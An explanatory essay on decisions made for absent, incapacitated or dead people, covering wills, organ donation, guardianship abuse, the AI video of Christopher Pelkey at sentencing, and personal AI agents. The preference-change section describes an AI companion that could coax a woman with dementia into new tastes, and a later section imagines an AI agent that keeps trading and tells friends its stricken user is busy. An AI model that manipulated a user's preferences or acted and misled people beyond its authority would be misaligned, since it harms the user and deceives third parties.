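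That figure may not hold for unresponsive patients in general. The patients were a convenience sample with a median age of 38, many had survived for months, and the rate at individual centres ranged from 2 to 45 per cent. The rate also varied with the cause of the injury. Of the 108 patients with traumatic injuries, 39 followed commands, compared with 4 of the 45 whose brains had gone without oxygen, often after a cardiac arrest.

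A negative result is only weak evidence that a patient cannot follow commands. Among another 112 patients who did follow commands at the bedside, the recordings detected this in only 43 (38 per cent). Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that an unresponsive patient can follow commands. If the test misses 62 per cent of those who can and never gives a false positive, a negative result lowers that chance only to 29 per cent. Telling the family that "the scan showed nobody is there" would be a serious mistake.

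A positive result is strong evidence that the patient understood an instruction and kept it in mind for several minutes. It does not show what treatment they want, or that they have the capacity to choose. A doctor could ask a patient to imagine tennis for "yes" and home for "no", and repeat each question five times. If the equipment read each answer correctly 80 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, the majority of the five readings would match the patient's answer 94 per cent of the time. But even if the patient reliably answered "yes" to "Do you want to live?", the doctor could not tell from this whether they know that they are paralysed, or have imagined the next ten years.

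The person's current answer would still matter. Doctors could start with questions whose answers they can check, such as a sibling's name, and then ask about pain, where a mistaken "yes" would do relatively little harm. Someone who can answer at all should have repeated chances to do so before anyone relies on a relative's memory or a prediction. An AI that decodes the person's signals should report unclear answers as unclear. It should not fill them in from the person's old emails, because the result would partly be a prediction based on the past.

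### Which preferences should an AI serve?

An AI that acts for someone over several years faces a further problem, because it can change what the person wants. Most value learning assumes that a person's preferences are fixed and the machine only has to discover them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They write the value of an event as

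R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

where the AI takes action *a* in situation *s*, which leads to situation *s*′, and θ stands for the person's current preferences. The same event can be good under one θ and bad under another, and the AI's actions can move the person from one to the other.

Suppose an AI companion helps a woman with early dementia to spend her days. She rates a day of reading, with help, at 5 and a day of television at 1. The AI could spend one day coaxing her towards television, after which she would rate television at 9 and reading at 2. The total over ten days depends on which of her preferences the AI uses:

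| Preferences used to judge all ten days | Help her to read | Coax her towards television |
|---|---|---|
| Those she had at the start | 50 | 10 |
| Those she has on each day | 50 | 82 |
| Those she has at the end | 50 | 90 |

An AI that maximises her satisfaction day by day would therefore change her tastes, even if nobody intended it to. Judging its actions by her original preferences prevents this. But suppose the illness makes reading miserable for her, and she comes to love television without any coaxing. An AI that followed her original preferences would keep reading to her. This resembles the dispute over Margo, in which Dworkin gives authority to the earlier preferences and Dresser gives more weight to the later ones.

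The preferences she would have developed without the AI's influence are not obviously the right ones to serve either, though they may seem like a good compromise. An AI that talks to her every day cannot avoid influencing her, and without its company she might have become lonely and depressed, which would have shaped her preferences too.

Another rule would let the AI depart from a default only if both her earlier and her present preferences favour doing so. This would block the coaxing, but the decision about Margo's pneumonia would depend on the default, because her directive is against antibiotics and her present enjoyment of life favours them. Whoever sets the default would therefore be choosing between her earlier and later wishes. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when preferences change, and found that each could either allow undesirable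 influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful.

The cause of the change still matters. If Margo's illness changed her, at least nobody steered her present preferences towards a convenient answer. If an AI spent months encouraging her to accept whatever was easiest to provide, her acceptance is poor evidence of what she wants. The AI would need a dated record of her preferences from before it began, and someone else should ask her about them from time to time.

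## What is owed to the wishes of the dead and the absent?

Carers can still ask a woman like Margo how her days are, even if she cannot weigh a medical decision. Nobody can consult the dead, and a missing person may be unreachable for years. The law gives their representatives different jobs. An executor carries out wishes that can no longer change, within limits that protect the living. Someone who looks after a missing person's affairs mostly tries to keep those affairs in order until the person returns.

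### Can anyone wrong the dead?

*Primum Non Nocere Mortuis* (Dees 2019) describes a man, Antonio, who told his family all his life that he did not want to donate his organs. When he dies, his wife Claire authorises the donation anyway. She reasons that a dead man has no interests and that the organs could save other people. If she is right that he has no interests, it is hard to say how she has wronged him.

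*The interests of the dead* (2006) quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought that some interests survive a person's death, "just as some of the debts and claims of his estate do". On his view, a desire is fulfilled when the desired thing happens, whether or not the person ever feels satisfied. A lie that ruins someone's reputation in a distant town therefore harms him even if he never hears of it. Feinberg saw no reason why the victim's death should change this, since the victim would not know about the lie in either case.

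This leaves the question of who is harmed. The philosopher George Pitcher distinguished the person after death, who is "so much dust", from the person who was once alive. Franchitti's *I Owe It to Her* explains that for Pitcher only the once-living person can be the victim. Suppose a woman spends her life building a business that collapses a year after she dies. The collapse shows that she had been working for something that was going to fail, but it does not change her past. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* reports that Feinberg likewise held that the harm "was true all along".

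Ernest Partridge denied that the dead have interests. He argued that an interest needs someone who stands to gain or lose, and that nothing that happens after a person's death can change any moment of their life. He summarized the absurdity he saw in the opposite view as "We owe X to P, and there is no P." He accepted that a slander that never affects a living man does not harm him either. But he thought it wrong to slander the dead or ignore their wills, because people care while alive about what will happen after they die, and so have good reason to maintain practices that let them plan for it. Joan Callahan also denied that interests can outlast the person who has them, and according to Dees, she explained wills in a similar way.

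Dees objects that if the dead have no interests, we should persuade people to stop worrying about what happens after they die, instead of keeping up institutions that encourage the worry. Dees also objects that some wrongs seem to damage no institution, and imagines a mother who has doctors retrieve sperm from her dead son so that she can have a grandchild, although he had been unenthusiastic about having children. Hardly anyone makes plans on the assumption that this won't happen to them. Partridge could answer that people do care how others will treat their bodies, even if they have never imagined this particular use. That answer works less well for a deathbed promise that nobody else heard, because breaking it would not weaken anyone's trust.

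*The vulnerability of the dead* compares two other cases that are difficult for Feinberg and Pitcher's account. If King Priam had died just before the Greeks reached Troy, the destruction of his city and family would still seem bad for him. But when critics discover a painter who died poor and convinced he had failed, the fame does not seem to have made his life any better. The paper attributes the difference to what mattered most in each case: Priam's projects and the painter's daily misery. A painter who had worked for posterity and cared little for his contemporaries would have got what he wanted.

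These philosophers would all tell an executor to carry out a will. They might disagree about how much the living should give up to do so, or about whether to honor a wish if nobody would know it had been ignored. A man might ask an AI system to delete his diary unread after he dies, and be the only person who knows that he asked. On Feinberg's view, keeping the diary would wrong the man. Partridge would have to say that keeping it is wrong because living users need to be able to rely on such systems.

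### How the law treats a will

A will takes effect after its writer has died and can no longer explain it, so the law requires precautions beforehand. Under England's Wills Act 1837, a will must be in writing, and the writer must sign it, or acknowledge the signature, in front of two witnesses present at the same time, who then sign it too. A witness cannot inherit under the will. These rules make forgery and pressure harder, and they distinguish a decision from a passing remark.

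The formal rules for wills can defeat what someone plainly wanted. Alfred and Maureen Rawlings each wanted to leave everything to the other and then to Terry Marley, whom they treated as a son. Their solicitor mixed up the documents, and each signed the other's will. After both had died, their two biological sons stood to inherit if the husband's will failed. The lower courts thought they could not save it, but in *Marley v Rawlings* (2014) the UK Supreme Court treated the mistake as a clerical error and corrected it.

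Some places let a court accept a document as a will even if it breaks the formal rules for wills. In 2017 a Queensland court accepted an unsent text message found on a dead man's phone. The message left his house and pension savings to his brother and nephew and ended with the words "my will". His widow objected that he had never sent it. In the United States, the model Uniform Probate Code lets a court excuse such defects if there is clear and convincing evidence that the person meant the document as a will, the same standard of proof that Missouri applied to Nancy Cruzan's wishes. An AI system that searches a dead person's messages could find many half-finished drafts, so courts that relax the formal rules have to look harder for signs that the writer had made up their mind.

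When the wording of a valid will is ambiguous, courts try to work out what the writer meant by it in the circumstances at the time. English law lets them consult outside evidence, such as letters. Courts may not replace the will with one they think the writer should have made.

The law limits what people can require after their death, even when their wishes are clear. French law reserves half of an estate for an only child, two-thirds for two children and three-quarters for three or more. English law lets certain relatives and dependants ask a court for reasonable provision, and it stops most private trusts from tying up property for more than 125 years. English courts have held since 1882 that instructions about one's own burial or cremation do not bind the executors. In 1975 a Missouri appeals court blocked a woman's instruction to demolish her house. The demolition would have wasted her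 estate's money, hurt her neighbours and benefited nobody.

Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, uses a thought experiment to explain why the dead's control should have limits. In an imagined country, people can write a "perpetual vote" into their wills to support their chosen party in every future election. This would be unfair to the living, since the dead neither suffer nor benefit from the result and cannot learn anything new. The same objection would apply to an AI that went on investing or campaigning for a dead user indefinitely. Even if the AI read the news, it could only guess whether the news would have changed the user's mind.

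### When the purpose of a gift fails

Charitable trusts can last forever, so some outlive their purposes. Courts then apply a doctrine called *cy-près*, from a Norman French phrase for "as near as possible", and redirect the money to a similar purpose. Francis Jackson, an American abolitionist, left one sum to turn public opinion against slavery and another to help people who had escaped from it. By the time the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided *Jackson v. Phillips* in 1867, slavery was illegal throughout the country. The court put the first sum towards educating freed people in the South and the second towards helping poor Black people in and around Boston.

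Courts are much less willing to redirect a gift just because it could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck left oil shares worth about $10 million for charitable purposes in Marin County, California, which was already wealthy. The shares' value soared after her death, and the foundation that managed the money wanted to spend some of it in poorer places nearby. In 1986 a court refused to allow this, because Buck had chosen Marin and the county could still use the money.

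The decision probably cost poorer people a good deal, but the alternative would be to let anyone with a better idea rewrite a gift. An AI system that managed a bequest could nearly always find a more efficient use for the money. The doctrine would require it to show first that the original purpose had failed. The Charities Act 2011, which governs charities in England and Wales, is somewhat more flexible. Under it, courts must weigh the spirit of the original gift and closeness to its purposes against the charity's need to be effective in current conditions.

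### When relatives overrule a decision to donate

Families in Britain sometimes overrule a relative's recorded wish to donate organs. In the year before its August 2026 announcement, NHS Organ Donation (2026) counted 167 families who overruled a relative's registered or expressed decision to donate. Families did not support donation in another 602 cases, 55 per cent of those approached. For what appears to be the previous year, NHS Organ Donation's *Organ transplant waiting list hits record high* reports that 173 families overruled a decision and 520 refused where the person had recorded no decision and the law presumed consent. The UK consent rate fell from 69 per cent in 2020/21 to 57 per cent in 2025/26, according to West Midlands News.

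In English law, a person's own consent to organ donation is enough, and relatives have no legal power to cancel it. But in practice donation goes ahead only with the family's support. There are some good reasons for this. Doctors need relatives to supply a medical history, and a public dispute with a grieving family could make other people reluctant to register. A wife may also know that her husband had changed his mind. The published figures on refusals do not distinguish families who reported a change of mind from those who could not bear the operation. Hospitals could ask families why they refused and record the answer.

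NHS Organ Donation's *Register or update your decision* warns people who sign up that their loved ones "will be asked to support this". A man who reads this might reasonably accept that his family will have a say, or he might think that staff will only ask them to help carry out his decision. The form could settle this by asking whether he wants his relatives to be able to refuse.

Recording a wish seems to help. About 90 per cent of families support donation when they know the person wanted it, compared with fewer than half when they do not. Part of that gap may exist because people who register come from families that already favour donation.

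Refusals get stronger protection than consent. In England, Claire could not lawfully donate Antonio's organs if he had still been refusing when he died, whereas a family can in practice prevent a donation that the person wanted. One could defend this difference by arguing that using someone's body against their will is worse than failing to use it. But preventing a wanted donation harms the patients waiting for organs and, if Feinberg is right, the dead person who wanted to donate.

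### The statement of Christopher Pelkey

Relatives who refuse a donation speak in their own names, but in an Arizona courtroom on 1 May 2025, a dead man, Christopher Pelkey, appeared to speak for himself. Gabriel Horcasitas had shot Pelkey at a red light in 2021, and a jury had convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, could not decide what to say at the sentencing. *After an Arizona man was shot* (Kim, 2025) reports that Wales had not forgiven Horcasitas but felt sure that her brother would have.

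Wales wrote a script in the voice of her brother, Pelkey. Her husband and a business partner used several AI tools to make a video of him delivering it, from a clip of about four and a half minutes and the photograph from his funeral. They digitally trimmed his beard and recreated his laugh. The figure in the video introduced itself as an AI version of Pelkey, thanked those who had come, and told Horcasitas that they could probably have been friends in another life. "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives," it said.

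Nobody objected. Judge Todd Lang told the court "I loved that AI" and described the forgiveness as genuine. He noted that the family had demanded the maximum sentence but said he "didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence", apparently meaning Pelkey. Lang then imposed 10.5 years, the longest term available. The prosecution had asked for 9 years and the defence for 7, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026).

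Horcasitas appealed, arguing that the lifelike video had given the statement undue emotional weight. The state and the family replied that the video was clearly the sister's work and no different from other videos shown at sentencings, as Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports. On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but overturned the sentence. The judges wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed and what Pelkey thought. Brown's *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (2026) explains that telling the court AI had made the video did not solve this, because the video still presented the sister's words as coming directly from Pelkey. The AI figure in the video had also claimed to be a true representation of who he was.

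Horcasitas received a longer sentence than the prosecution wanted, although the video's message of forgiveness might have been expected to help him. Perhaps forgiveness made the victim seem more admirable and his death therefore worse. The appeal judges had no doubt that the video influenced the sentence, but admitted that they could not tell exactly how.

The figure in the video would have delivered whatever Pelkey's sister, Wales, wrote, so the video was not evidence of his wishes. Suppose a judge initially thinks Pelkey was as likely to have forgiven Horcasitas as not, and gives Wales's opinion a weight of 3 to 1. Hearing her opinion raises the probability of forgiveness to 75 per cent. Seeing a realistic figure repeat it should leave the probability there. If the judge treats the figure as a second witness as reliable as Wales, the odds become 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, although nobody has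 learned anything new about Pelkey.

Wales's opinion had some value, because she was close to her brother and attributed to him a forgiveness she did not feel. But she told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she meant the video to sway the judge. If she had given her opinion in her own name, the defence could have responded to it as hers.

Better evidence was available in the courtroom. Pelkey's brother read out something Pelkey had written, and the video included real footage of him, which the appeal court allowed. A search tool like Marchegiani's retriever might have found more of his own words, whereas a script that a language model composed from his messages would still have been only a prediction.

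Some experts saw little to worry about in 2025, and one told Kim that the video's effect was limited because a judge, not a jury, had watched it. Lang's reaction suggests that legal training doesn't do much to protect a judge from being swayed by such a video. In October 2026 the resentencing had no firm date, and Wales was prepared to read the same script aloud herself. "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will," she told Gault. Reading it herself would correct the attribution, as long as she says that the words are hers.

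### Looking after things for someone who is away

Suppose a pipe bursts in an empty house while its owner is sailing across the Pacific. A neighbour breaks in, turns off the water and pays a plumber. Roman law called this *negotiorum gestio*, the management of another person's affairs without a mandate, and many legal systems still recognise it. The neighbour can recover reasonable expenses if the work was useful when it began, even if it later failed. The Roman jurist Ulpian gave the example of someone who props up a building that later burns down.

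Under the German Civil Code, the neighbour must act in the owner's interest, with regard to the owner's actual or presumed wishes. He must tell the owner as soon as he can and, unless delay would be dangerous, wait for a decision. Afterwards he must report what he did, account for the money and hand over anything he received. If he should have realised that the owner would object, he may have to pay for any resulting damage even if he did the work carefully. In an emergency, he is liable only for deliberate harm or gross negligence.

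English and American courts are more suspicious of uninvited help, partly because an owner should not have to pay for services that nobody ordered, but they make exceptions for necessity. In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), a horse arrived at a station with nobody there to collect it. The railway put it in a stable, and an English court made the owner pay the bill.

Someone who disappears may leave behind a mortgage and a family without an income. German courts can appoint a curator for an adult whose whereabouts are unknown and whose property needs attention. In England and Wales, the Guardianship (Missing Persons) Act 2017 lets a court appoint a guardian for a missing person's property, usually after they have been missing for at least 90 days. People often call the Act Claudia's Law, after Claudia Lawrence, who disappeared from York in 2009. The appointment lasts up to four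 years, though the court can make a new one. The guardian must act in the missing person's best interests, and a public official supervises the work. Separate legislation lets a court declare someone dead, normally after seven years without news.

When the owner returns, he can ratify what someone did in his name without permission, which makes it binding as if he had authorised it from the start. American law requires him to know the important facts first, so his silence is not approval if he never received a report. He also cannot keep the profitable part of a deal and reject the rest. A dead person cannot ratify anything. An executor may approve a transaction for the estate, but that does not show what the dead person would have thought of it.

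These laws suggest a common rule, which is that anyone acting for an absent person should do only what cannot wait, prefer steps the owner can undo, and account for everything afterwards. The neighbour should stop the leak but not renovate the kitchen, even if he is sure the owner would love it. Selling fruit that is rotting in the owner's warehouse leaves the owner more options than letting it rot, because the money will still be available when the owner returns. The rule is harder to apply to a falling investment, where both selling and waiting may cause an irreversible loss. The manager then has to consider what the owner would probably have wanted, and the owner's earlier habits are the best guide.

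### When an agent's authority ends

Unlike the neighbour, an agent has a mandate, but it may end without the agent's knowledge. Under the traditional common law, an agent's authority ended when the person who gave it died or lost capacity, because an agent could do only what that person could still do. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors went on defending a lawsuit without knowing that their client had become insane. The English Court of Appeal held that they no longer had authority and made them pay the other side's costs. But in 2015 the same court held that a client's loss of capacity does not automatically end a solicitor's engagement, and American statutes protect an agent who acts in good faith without knowing that the person has died.

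The old rule also made an ordinary power of attorney useless to people planning for dementia, since the power lapsed just when they needed it. The alternative was to ask a court for a guardian, which was slow, public and expensive. Virginia allowed a durable power of attorney, which survives incapacity, in the 1950s, and the other American states followed. England introduced enduring powers in 1985 and replaced them with lasting powers in 2007. All of these still end at death, when an executor or administrator takes over. The change lets people choose who will manage their money, but it also lets the agent act when the person who chose them can no longer watch what they do. Abuse of these powers is a serious problem.

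Under German law, a mandate normally continues after the person who gave it dies or loses capacity, unless something suggests that they wanted it to end. If it does end, the agent must still deal with urgent matters until the heirs can take over.

### Personal AI agents after the user has gone

Suppose a man gives an AI agent access to his email, bank account and brokerage. He tells it to pay his bills, answer routine messages and trade shares within a limit. Then he has a severe stroke. The agent still has every password, and nothing in his accounts shows that he can no longer supervise it. For weeks, it may keep trading and telling his friends that he is busy.

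The software has access to his accounts, but that access does not give it authority to act for him. A program cannot hold a durable power of attorney or serve as a health care agent. American law on electronic transactions lets a program form a contract for its user without anyone reviewing it, but this does not settle whether a standing instruction should survive the user's death or incapacity. The safest course for a user is to give a person a durable power of attorney that expressly covers online accounts and any AI agents that use them.

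Most American states have adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (2015), a model law on digital estates. It ranks the sources of a user's wishes:

1. A choice that the user made in the provider's own online tool comes first, if the user could change it at any time.
2. If there is no such choice, the user's will, trust or power of attorney applies.
3. If those do not cover the matter either, the provider's terms of service decide.

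An executor can usually get a list of the messages a dead person sent and received, but can read their contents only if the person consented. An agent under a power of attorney likewise needs an express grant to read them. These limits protect the user's correspondents as well as the user. But giving the online tool priority over a will can produce odd results. A woman who named her boyfriend in a tool ten years ago and forgot about it may have overridden the will she signed last month.

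German law treats online accounts more like letters, which pass to heirs. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the parents of a 15-year-old girl killed by a train could read her Facebook messages because they had inherited her contract with the company. English law is less settled on access. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that some digital things can count as personal property, which helps with assets such as cryptocurrency, but it doesn't give anyone a right to open a dead person's email.

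Several large providers offer their own tools. Google's Inactive Account Manager lets a user choose how many months of inactivity trigger it, who then receives data, and whether Google deletes the account. Apple lets a user name a legacy contact, who can use an access key and a death certificate to get three years of access to much of the account's data. A Facebook legacy contact can manage a memorial page but cannot read private messages. Of these, only Google's tool would help a family whose relative is alive but incapacitated.

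These tools were designed for stored data and don't address the problems created by an AI agent that keeps acting. If the agent keeps using the man's email, his account may never look inactive, so Google may never contact the people he chose. His daughter could also ask the agent to summarise his private messages and so learn things the provider would have refused to give her.

The rule for absent owners gives a reasonable default. When the man stops responding, the agent should try to reach him and then the contacts he named. Until it knows more, it could pay the rent and the insurance premium, because he might lose his home if they go unpaid, but it should stop trading and writing to friends as if he were there. If he has lost capacity, it should send a record of what it has done to whoever holds his power of attorney and take instructions from that person within the limits of the power.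 If he has died, it should stop making payments, preserve the records, and give the executor those they are entitled to see. A user could agree to exceptions in advance, such as keeping the heating on in an empty house.

The agent may be wrong about what has happened to its user. A week's silence is much more likely to mean a holiday than a death, and a false report of death could give a relative access to the accounts of someone who is still alive. The agent should pause risky activity early, since the user can restart it, but require proof such as a death certificate before it discloses or deletes anything.

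### Speaking for people who miss a meeting

An AI delegate could also take part in a discussion for someone who is absent. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried this in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), fine-tuning language models to stand in for members of a group seeking consensus. They considered a stand-in successful if the group reached the same outcome as it would have with the person taking part.

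This definition can hide poor representation. In a group of 20, one person's contribution often makes no difference to the result, so a delegate could misstate that person's view and still meet the definition. The person may also have wanted the others to hear an objection even if it changed nothing.

Deliberation is supposed to give people the chance to change their minds, and a delegate cannot know whether a new argument would have persuaded the absent person. If a villager who is away at sea once opposed a wind farm because of the noise, and the developer now proposes quieter turbines, her delegate can report her objection and the reason for it, but casting her vote for the new plan would be a guess. The delegate could instead abstain or, if the decision can wait, vote provisionally and let her reverse the vote when she returns. For someone who has died, it is better to read out what they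 wrote, with its date, and leave the voting to people who will live with the result.

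## How do proxies come to serve themselves?

Someone who cannot make a decision usually cannot supervise the person who makes it for them. Proxy capture occurs when a proxy serves their own interests, or those of whoever controls the proxy, instead of the interests of the person they represent.

A son may refuse surgery for his mother out of ignorance, because he never learned that she would want it. He may be projecting, if he refuses because he dreads hospitals and assumes that she does too. Or he may have captured the decision for his own benefit, if he refuses because the surgery would reduce his inheritance. A letter in which she asks for surgery would correct his ignorance and probably his projection, but a son protecting his inheritance has a reason to hide or destroy the letter.

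A proxy may sincerely believe his own account of a decision, and having an interest in the outcome does not prove that he is serving himself. One decision rarely shows whether he is, but a long series can, because honest mistakes should sometimes favour him and sometimes not. If a guardian makes ten close calls, each as likely to cost him money as to earn it, all ten will favour him by luck only about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰).

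### Getting appointed

Whoever asks a court for a guardian often suggests who it should be. Kornicki (2026), in *The hospital called the court*, summarises a Chicago Tribune investigation that counted 369 guardianship petitions filed by Chicago-area hospitals over their own patients in 18 months. When a patient had money or property, the hospitals usually proposed one particular private company, which charges more than the county's public guardian. (Kornicki campaigns against guardianship abuse, so the figures are more useful than the commentary.)

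Hospitals gain a bed when a patient is discharged, but these figures do not show that they shared in the company's fees. Many patients who lack capacity cannot move to a nursing home until someone has authority to agree to it, and some nursing homes refuse to admit them without a guardian. Daniel Ricotta, a hospital physician in Boston, told The Hospitalist that a typical hospital might have 10 to 20 people waiting for a guardian at any time. LFSRM's *Older Adult Program* offers guardianship services to hospitals as a way to "reduce financial losses" from patients who are hard to discharge.

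Patients also have reasons to want to leave. *Prolonged Hospitalization and Adverse Events in Veterans Awaiting Guardianship* (Smeraglio, Heppe and colleagues, 2025) followed 170 veterans whose median stay was 38.5 days, and some came to harm in hospital while they waited. The hospital's interests and the patient's are more likely to differ over where the patient goes. In many of the Chicago cases, guardianship made it easier to send patients to poor-quality nursing homes, sometimes over relatives' objections, according to the Tribune article as reproduced by Justice in Aging, a legal advocacy group. This can happen without anyone at the hospital intending it, because a discharge planner who wants a safe place by Friday may not look for a better one.

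Care homes also have a motive to seek guardians for residents whose bills are unpaid. In 2015 the New York Times described Lillian Palermo, a woman with dementia who had given her husband power of attorney and made him her health care proxy. After he disputed her bills and complained about her care, her Manhattan nursing home asked a court to give a guardian control of her affairs, including her money. The newspaper also reported that Hunter College researchers had found that nursing homes brought more than 12 per cent of the 700 Manhattan guardianship cases they examined. Not all of these were attempts to collect debts, because some residents have nobody to apply for the public benefits that would pay for their care.

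A person can gain control of someone else's affairs without going to court. In 2005, Irma Schwarzberg, an 87-year-old in New Jersey, gave power of attorney to a caregiver who worked with a lawyer named Barbara Lieberman. About a year later, someone took out a $405,000 reverse mortgage on Schwarzberg's house. Kornicki reports in *Easy Prey* (2026) that investigators put the theft from her at $112,000.

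### Controlling who sees the person

Once in charge, a proxy can decide who visits, who hears medical news and sometimes where the person lives. A proxy who uses these powers to isolate the person keeps away the people most likely to notice a theft. The proxy also keeps away those who remember what the person used to say, and so becomes the only source on the person's wishes.

April Parks, a private guardian in southern Nevada, controlled older people's money, property and almost every other part of their lives. Law enforcement officials said she exploited at least 150 of them, according to the Boulder City Review's *Former guardian, partners indicted*. One of them, Herman Mesloh, who is blind, told the newspaper he spent six months isolated from his wife against his will. Another said Parks separated her from her family and friends.

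A guardian can have much the same effect without any evident gain. In Minnesota, a guardian moved John Roland to an assisted living facility hours away from Beverly, his wife of about fifty years, who does not drive. John died soon afterwards. Kornicki (2026), in *50 years together*, takes the case from a 2024 article in the Minnesota Star Tribune. The account illustrates how much power a guardian has over a marriage, but it doesn't suggest that this one profited from the move.

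A proxy may have to keep out a dangerous visitor, such as a nephew who arrives with documents for the person to sign. But a proxy with a good reason can write it down, set a date to reconsider the decision, and tell someone outside the household.

### Interpreting an ambiguous wish

Suppose a father said for years that he did not want to be a burden. His children can quote him accurately and still interpret his words in ways that benefit themselves. A daughter who will inherit his savings may take them as a refusal of expensive treatment, while a son who lives rent-free in his house may take them as a wish to stay at home, whatever help that requires.

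Institutions can also favor either continuing or stopping treatment, depending on how they earn money. A hospital that bills for each procedure gains if the family takes an unclear remark as a wish for more treatment. One that receives a fixed sum for the whole admission loses money with every extra week. An insurer saves money if treatment stops. Insurers seldom act as proxies, but one that declines to cover home nursing may leave the family unable to follow a patient's clear wish to be at home.

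The best-known American dispute concerned Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman whose heart stopped in 1990 and who never regained awareness. In 1998 her husband asked a court to end her tube feeding, saying she had told him she would not want to live that way. He was also her heir, and a malpractice award had left about $700,000 for her care. A guardian ad litem pointed out this conflict and noted that the husband had first raised her wishes years after the collapse, when he already had the award. But her parents, who wanted the feeding to continue, would have been next in line to inherit if he had divorced her. The judge relied partly on testimony from the husband's brother and sister-in-law and found clear and convincing evidence that she would have refused the feeding. The husband's financial interest was a reason to examine his account closely, but it did not prove the account false.

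### Choosing the moment

A proxy who cannot change a person's answer may still be able to choose when to ask. Suppose a woman with dementia is asked whether she wants to sell her house, and she agrees on one day in five and refuses on the others. If her son asks on ten days and her answers are independent, he has an 89 per cent chance of hearing at least one yes (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The sale document will record only the day she agreed, whereas notes of every conversation would also show the nine other attempts.

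Quick appointments can also shut out people who might object. Gary Brown was still working out what to do for his father, a retired Chicago bus driver, when a judge approved a temporary guardianship that took the decisions away from the son. The Tribune told his story in an article reposted by the campaign group NASGA (2025). Emergencies do require quick appointments, but a temporary guardian can make changes that a later court order can't reverse. Rudy North told the Boulder City Review that Parks moved him and his wife out of their home and into assisted living, and soon afterwards sold nearly everything they owned.

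A proxy can benefit just as much from delay. A grandson who lives on his grandmother's pension has a reason to put off any conversation about stopping treatment, because the payments end when she dies.

### Handling the money

Of the ways proxies serve themselves, theft is the easiest to prove because bank records survive. On 20 August 2026 a federal jury convicted Linda Laird, who had been her grandmother's co-guardian. Laird and her father stole more than $21,000 in Social Security benefits and took over $100,000 from the grandmother's accounts, according to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *Maryland Woman Found Guilty of Financial Exploitation of an Elderly Incapacitated Victim* (2026). Laird spent the money on jewellery, designer shoes and football tickets while her grandmother lived in a nursing home.

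The Parks case ended in pleas equivalent to no contest. In 2019 a judge sentenced Parks to 16 to 40 years in prison and ordered her to pay almost $560,000 in restitution, the Las Vegas Sun reported. Her husband and her office manager also went to prison.

Other losses may be legal. A professional guardian can charge for each phone call and visit, and the represented person cannot say that a call was unnecessary. A family member can keep an elderly woman in a cheap care home to preserve the estate. No money would be missing from her accounts, so someone would find the loss only by asking whether she would have spent it on a better home.

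### When relatives' costs are the person's concern

People who love their families care what happens to them, so a proxy who considers the burden on relatives is not necessarily being selfish. Patients in the research on priorities discussed earlier wanted, among other things, to spare their families. If a father always said he would rather leave his house to his children than spend it on a few more months in intensive care, his daughter follows his wishes by declining treatment, even though she inherits. She would be serving herself if she gave the inheritance more weight in the decision than he did.

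Caring for someone can also ruin the carer's health. A wife who has hardly slept for a year may move her husband to a nursing home that he would have disliked. He might well have told her to do it, but she is entitled to stop even if he would not have, because how much care she gives is also a decision about her own life. She should be able to say "I can't do this any longer" without having to claim that he would have wanted to go. If a hospital accepts only reasons that concern the patient, she has an incentive to invent one, and the next proxy will then have false evidence about what he wanted.

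Barring everyone with a stake from serving as a proxy would exclude most of the people who know the person. It would not remove self-interest either, since a stranger who serves instead usually charges a fee.

### How common is it?

Nobody knows how proxies come to serve themselves. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public spending for Congress, collected hundreds of allegations of abuse by guardians in 45 states and the District of Columbia between 1990 and 2010. GAO's *Guardianships* (2010) describes in detail 20 closed cases in which guardians stole or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. One guardian, a former taxi driver in Missouri, embezzled more than $640,000 from an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease, whom county workers found living in the guardian's filthy basement.

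These cases show what can happen but not how often it does. GAO chose cases in which a court or agency had already found guilt or liability, and favoured those with professional guardians or large losses. The allegations can't show how often abuse happens either, because nobody had proved them. GAO also needed the number of guardianships to calculate a rate, but could find no organisation that tracked it. Six years later, GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) still described the extent of abuse as unknown, since officials in six states could not supply reliable figures. According to the National Center on Elder Abuse, there may not even be a count of guardians whom courts removed for misconduct.

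Complaints are a poor substitute for a measured rate of abuse. Minnesota's complaint office had one staff member and an intern to deal with nearly 300 complaints over two years, and had substantiated 31 when the Star Tribune wrote about it. Many of the others may have been true, but the office had few people to investigate them. Second Wave Media's *How can Michigan fix a guardianship system that fails some kids* states that few court-appointed guardians intentionally take advantage of the people in their care. That may be right, but it is not a measured rate.

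Powers of attorney are even harder to count, because most American agents never have to register the document or report to a court. Nobody knows how many powers are in use or how many are abused. Lieberman's scheme took $3.9 million from sixteen people, only three of whom had guardians who were required to file accounts. In England, where enduring powers had to be registered once the person began to lose capacity, the judge Denzil Lush estimated in 1998 that financial abuse occurred in 10 to 15 per cent of registered cases. Lush had long experience of these disputes, but his estimate did not come from a survey.

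In the newest study of guardianship, Shannon Clare, Kahli Zietlow and colleagues examined 236 patients over 60 for whom the University of Michigan's hospital sought a guardian between 2019 and 2024. Michigan gives spouses and adult children no automatic authority to make medical decisions. Courts granted 91 per cent of the petitions. *The Hospital Pipeline* (Kornicki, 2026) reports that of the 211 patients who lived long enough to get a guardian, just over half got someone they knew and the rest got a professional. Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, were much more likely to get a professional. Nearly all the patients had come from their own homes, but only 20 per cent went back.

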